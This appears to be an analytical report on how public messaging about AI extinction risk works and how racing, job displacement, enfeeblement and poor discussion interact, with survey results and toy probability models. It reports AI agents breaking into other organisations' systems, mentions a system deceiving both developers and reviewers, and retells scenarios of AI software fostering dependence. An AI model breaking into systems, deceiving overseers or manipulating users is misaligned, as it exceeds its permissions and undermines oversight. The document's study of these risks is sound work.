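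Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which could suggest that the headlines distracted them from those harms. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of that many tests would be expected to reach the usual standard of significance by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was tiny and in the opposite direction.

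This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but it is little evidence about the effect of years of coverage. The distraction argument is also partly about institutions, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and no survey experiment can show how funders and regulators divide their attention.

Participants in the third experiment rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as that of present harms. This is puzzling, because human extinction would surely be worse than misinformation. Perhaps they gave high numbers to everything that sounded bad, or did not clearly picture extinction. Either would suggest that people can say they are concerned about extinction without having thought much about it.

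That may help to explain why messages about extinction are a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a pool of 18 and asked which would be most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk came last overall, and did only slightly better among people under 25. This method only ranks the messages against each other, so the message in last place might still persuade many people. Trippenbach and most of his co-authors also work for organisations that run campaigns, and they were arguing for a position.

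A British trial had a similar result. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults in March 2026 to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58 and extinction 14. The essay also cites the largest protest so far by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction. It drew about 300 people in London, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because signing a petition takes much less time than joining a protest. Both experiments also took place before the break-in and the warnings of September 2026.

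In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about AI catastrophe raised people's estimate of the risk the most, but a hopeful one increased support for regulation the most, apparently because it made regulation seem more likely to work. This fits the worry that people who hear only about doom may give up, though the fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause.

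Engagious found that an example could be more persuasive than an authority. In July 2026 it told separate groups of conservatives and liberals that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. The liberals found this fairly convincing, but the conservatives did not. In August it replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard the story, and many were horrified. Warnings that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script and was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules. It does fit Martin's account of why the subject gained national attention.

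A live argument can reach people who have chosen to listen. The title of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarises its thesis. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard event about the book in March 2026. Among 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event, the median estimate of existential risk afterwards was 70 percent. Machine learning researchers have given a median of 5 percent for a similar question. People who attend such an event are hardly typical, so the result doesn't show how the argument would affect anyone else.

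### Parties and election money

Unlike worry about climate change, worry about AI has not yet split American voters by party. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64 percent of Americans held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent thought development was too slow.

Conservatives and liberals in Engagious' groups had different concerns. Conservatives distrusted company heads and disliked the idea of "more regulation", but they accepted specific measures such as government testing and an emergency off switch. They also worried more than liberals about China. Liberals were more willing to accept rules but doubted that anyone would enforce them. Participants supported the proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that politicians could agree on some precautions without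 first agreeing about the risk of extinction.

Politicians share some of this agreement. Grassley and Coons come from different parties, and LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that some prominent opponents of SB 1047, the vetoed California safety bill, approved of SB 53. But the president has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", and the governor who ordered his state to keep saying it is a Democrat. A quarrel over a name is trivial in itself, but it makes the subject harder to discuss with the other side if people's choice of words shows which side they are on.

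Election spending on AI has so far divided the industry more than the political parties. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a $125 million political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and a $20 million donation by Anthropic to a rival group, Public First Action. Both groups support Democrats and Republicans. The larger fund announced in 2025 that it would oppose Alex Bores, a Democrat who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Such spending can discourage talk of extinction without changing anyone's mind about it. A legislator who privately fears AI may avoid the subject to avoid a few million dollars of hostile advertising, without anyone else knowing why.

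### Decisions that followed

In the clearest but smallest case of talk changing a decision, OpenAI stopped threatening to take away former employees' shares because Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement and journalists wrote about it. No new law or accident forced the change.

Examples of talk about extinction affecting AI development are harder to find. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 mostly followed incidents and would probably have happened even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Martin notes that Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay the company's stock market listing, but a company may have several reasons to put off a listing, and delaying one does not slow down research. The best candidate is Anthropic's postponement of its next model. No incident prompted it, and it came eleven weeks after Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, when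 doing nothing would have been embarrassing. But Amodei also made the decision to postpone, so both the essay and the decision may reflect what he already believed.

Governments have changed what they say more than what they do. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. Even so, Britain's promised AI bill has stalled. In the United States, the weeks of alarm in September led to an accord that companies can ignore without penalty. Investors reacted faster than either government. AI shares fell after the company heads called for a slowdown, which gave other executives a reason to hesitate before joining them.

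## How the four conditions strengthen or weaken one another

A single company can suffer from several of the four conditions at once, though Critch and Krueger describe them separately. Basu recounts that in September 2026, OpenAI was presenting products that would make AI more independent when the New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff, months before OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems. If the report is right, the company was in a hurry and its leaders ignored staff who had seen the danger. Poor discussion inside the company probably made racing more harmful there.

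The evidence for the main links varies a lot:

| Link | Effect on risk | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Racing speeds up automation | raises | modelled |
| Dependence on AI income makes governments less willing to slow a race | raises | conjectured, by analogy |
| Heavy reliance on AI makes reviewers less careful | raises | observed over short periods |
| Poor discussion prevents agreements that could end a race | raises | modelled |
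| Racing discourages open discussion | raises | modelled, with a few observed cases |
| Accidents bring pressure for control | lowers | observed |
| Job losses bring pressure for control | lowers | observed with older technologies, conjectured for AI |

### Links that raise the risk

Better AI lets employers automate more work, so a race between developers should bring economic displacement sooner. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a second race, among the firms that use AI. Each firm keeps everything it saves by replacing a worker, but the worker then spends less, which lowers every firm's sales.

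Suppose ten firms can each replace a worker with AI. Each replacement saves the employer $20,000, but the worker's lost spending costs each of the ten firms $3,000. A firm that replaces one worker is $17,000 better off. If all ten do it, each saves $20,000 but loses $30,000. A firm that held back alone would still lose $27,000 and save nothing, so no voluntary agreement to limit layoffs would last. *The AI Layoff Trap* concludes that only a tax on automation would help. The model covers one industry in one period, and the trap would be weaker if owners spent their savings on the firms' products. There is no sign of such a spiral in employment figures for 2026.

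The idea that governments will become too dependent on AI to restrain it rests mostly on comparisons. Critch and Russell point out that people built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulation. They also mention ants that feed on acacia trees until they can no longer digest anything else, and so have to protect the trees. Their tobacco example is more encouraging, because governments earned a lot from tobacco taxes and still restricted smoking, though it took decades. The United States still gets most of its tax revenue from people's work, so its government does not yet depend on AI companies for its income.

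People already tend to check AI's work carelessly, and a race would make this worse by giving them less time. Critch and Krueger suggest that displacement could cause enfeeblement, since people might grow physically and mentally weaker if machines did most of their work. This is a conjecture, and the effect would depend on what people did with their free time.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms may race because neither knows that the other would rather hold back. Better discussion could help them, but a lack of discussion isn't always the obstacle. The Star reports that in October President Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

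Racing and silence can also make each other worse. A company in a race has reason to hide its fears, and rivals that don't know about those fears may race harder. Whether this loop levels off depends on how much further racing each unit of extra racing eventually causes. If each unit causes another half a unit, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, or 2 units. If each causes another 0.9, the total is 10. If each causes one or more, racing keeps growing until something else stops it. Nobody has measured this number for any pair of conditions, so the loops could be mild or very dangerous.

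### Links that lower it

Accidents have already made companies and governments more cautious. OpenAI paused some of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Basu describes the White House Accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The Accord is voluntary, but it vaguely mentions future "laws or regulations", so the government could still impose tougher rules.

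An accident creates pressure to control AI only if people survive it, notice it, understand it and talk about it. Enfeeblement and poor discussion could therefore do harm by preventing an accident from serving as a warning.

Job losses could have a similar effect, because people who lose their livelihoods tend to organise. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives political instability as an example of a second-order effect, because it follows from mass unemployment rather than directly from AI. Instability could lead to strict limits on AI, or it could leave a government too weak to enforce any. If *The AI Layoff Trap* is right that automation eventually hurts owners as well as workers, some owners might support limits too.

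### When two checks fail together

Suppose a developer and outside reviewers each have a 0.1 probability of failing to recognise a dangerous system. If their failures are unrelated, the probability that the system gets past both is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Now suppose racing raises the developer's probability of failure to 0.3, and enfeeblement raises the reviewers' to 0.3. The table shows the probability that a dangerous system gets through, both when the failures are unrelated and when they overlap as much as possible.

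| Conditions present | Unrelated failures | Overlapping failures |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Racing only | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Enfeeblement only | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.30 |

If failures are unrelated, racing and weakened outside reviewers each add 0.02 to the risk on their own, but together they add 0.08, because racing sends more dangerous systems to reviewers who have become worse at recognising them. Ending the race would therefore reduce the risk by 0.06 (from 0.09 to 0.03) in a society with weakened reviewers, three times the reduction of 0.02 (from 0.03 to 0.01) in a society whose reviewers have not weakened.

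When the failures overlap, the risk starts out ten times as high, and neither condition alone changes it. If only the developer gets worse, the reviewers still catch everything they caught before. If both get worse, the risk triples. Someone who studied racing and enfeeblement separately could conclude that both were harmless.

The developer and the reviewers could miss the same faults because they use the same tests or the same AI assistant, or because the system deceives them both in the same way. Sienicki and Sienicki warn more generally that failures may become correlated when important institutions depend on shared models. But if the outside reviewers happened to catch everything the developer missed, nothing would get through, even with both figures at 0.3. Finding reviewers who look for different faults may therefore be more valuable than making similar reviewers slightly better.

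The probabilities here are invented. No experiment has measured how much racing raises a developer's chance of missing a danger. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could not, because it had no group without rivals. Racing might also shorten the outside review, and so could raise both probabilities without any enfeeblement.

### Gradual erosion and decisive failures

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. According to the decisive hypothesis, it happens abruptly, typically because of one superintelligent system. In a well-known example, a system told to make as many paperclips as possible uses up everything people need to live. According to the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions from many AI systems wear down society's resilience until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

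Loss of resilience matters because small shocks are more common than large ones. Suppose shocks of strength 10 or more occur about once in a thousand years, and shocks of strength 5 or more about once in a century. A society that used to collapse only at strength 10 and now collapses at strength 5 is about ten times as likely to collapse in any given year, even though the shocks haven't changed.

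Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, convincing fakes have destroyed public trust, and criminals can hack household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments can't agree on a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Economic displacement and poor discussion contribute to the disaster, though neither would have caused it alone.

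One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as Covid-19 did. But those connections also helped people recover, because scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence and companies sold vaccines across borders. Kasirzadeh also counts an irreversible collapse as an existential catastrophe, while Critch and Krueger count only extinction. Nothing in the story kills everyone, so it doesn't meet Critch and Krueger's definition.

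Gradual erosion could still lead to extinction by making a decisive failure more likely. A war, for instance, could leave people unable to control a system already in use. The conditions that weaken people may build up over decades while the catastrophic deployment is a single event, so both hypotheses could be true of the same disaster.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class mass unemployment and enfeeblement as accumulative risks, and races and coordination failures as "risk amplifiers", which make every kind of risk worse. On that view, slowing a race would do more good than an equally large reduction in unemployment. The evidence isn't good enough to confirm this ranking, and unemployment might also amplify other risks if it destabilised governments.

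Kasirzadeh recommends different precautions for each hypothesis. Governments would need central control of the most advanced AI to prevent a decisive failure, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. To prevent accumulation, they would need many specialised bodies that monitor their own fields and share warning signs, as financial regulators do. It is hard to know how close society is to a critical threshold, and Kasirzadeh leaves that problem to future research. Until someone can measure this, almost any run of bad news could seem to support the accumulative hypothesis.

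### Sorting causes by accountability

Critch and Russell divide the causes of large-scale harm by who made the AI, what they expected and what they intended. Their taxonomy has six types:

- **Diffusion of responsibility:** Many groups contributed, and no single group is mainly accountable.
- **Bigger than expected:** The creators did not expect a major effect on society.
- **Worse than expected:** They expected a major effect but not a harmful one.
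- **Wilful indifference:** They foresaw harm as a side effect and went ahead.
- **Criminal weaponisation:** Criminals built the AI to do harm.
- **State weaponisation:** A state built it to do harm, for example in a war.

The types resemble Critch and Krueger's five deployment errors, but they separate people who don't care about harm from those who intend it, whereas Critch and Krueger put both under voluntary release. The taxonomy is useful for deciding whom to regulate, while the four conditions help explain why people make the errors. For instance, a race could make indifference more common even if no company wants to hurt anyone. As Critch and Tsimerman note, the taxonomy does not explicitly consider the killing of all humans, so a harm can fit one of its types and still be far from an extinction risk.

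One of Critch and Russell's stories shows how enfeeblement could make international agreements harder to reach. Governments start using AI software to negotiate treaties, and the software learns to keep its users coming back. It settles the small disputes that bother individual officials while making the agreements more and more complicated, until governments can't handle foreign affairs without it. Trade declines, and wars become more frequent. If these governments wanted to end an AI race, they would need a treaty, and their diplomats could no longer write one on their own.

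In another story, a company finds that it can attract users by creating problems that only its products solve. Some employees object, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds no fault because nobody understands the company's system well enough to detect one. Speaking up does little good because the auditors cannot check whether the employees are right.

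### Remedies that conflict

Secrecy can slow a race but make discussion worse. In Ding's model of laboratories that warn about dangerous abilities, a confidential channel for warnings makes a rival less likely to speed up after each public one. Paying laboratories more to give warnings produces more of them, but up to a point it also makes a rival more likely to speed up after each one. The model includes rivals and the people who repair vulnerable software, but not voters or legislators, who would hear less if laboratories gave some warnings in private.

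Similarly, if every safety test is public, developers may fix only the faults that the tests look for. Critch and Krueger therefore recommend hiding some tests for very high-stakes systems from the developers. This should make developers and reviewers less likely to make the same mistakes, but it also makes it harder for other researchers to check whether the hidden tests are any good.

Automated oversight can check far more work than people can, and a company in a race may be unable to manage without it. However, reviewers who rely on it get less practice and may miss the same faults the software misses. Critch and Krueger add that people who turn to AI for help with decisions might trust each other less. If staff judged a random sample of cases before seeing the software's result, reviewing those cases would take longer, but the company would find out how often the software was wrong.

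Companies may deploy AI systems sooner if the systems are easier to control. Suppose each new system has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, and companies release ten. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18 percent. If better methods of control halve the risk from each system, the total falls to about 10 percent. But if companies respond by releasing thirty systems, it rises to about 26 percent. Companies would have to more than double their releases for the improvement to backfire, and they may not do that. Seat belts saved many lives, even though some economists had worried that drivers would cancel out the benefit by driving more recklessly. Critch and Krueger also worry that methods that work on today's systems may give people false confidence about stronger ones. For example, a faulty machine is easy to switch off, but not if a country's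 food distribution depends on it.

Efforts to help displaced workers can also make a race harder to stop. A government that taxes AI companies to support people without jobs would lose some of that revenue if it slowed AI down. A tax on automation would discourage layoffs directly, but a country that introduced it alone might fall behind its rivals. The tax would raise less money the more layoffs it prevented.

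A few remedies could ease two conditions at once. Critch and Krueger suggest regular drills in which AI systems hand control back to people. The drills would provide some paid work and keep people in practice, but they would also take time, so a company in a race would be tempted to skip them unless its competitors had to run them too.
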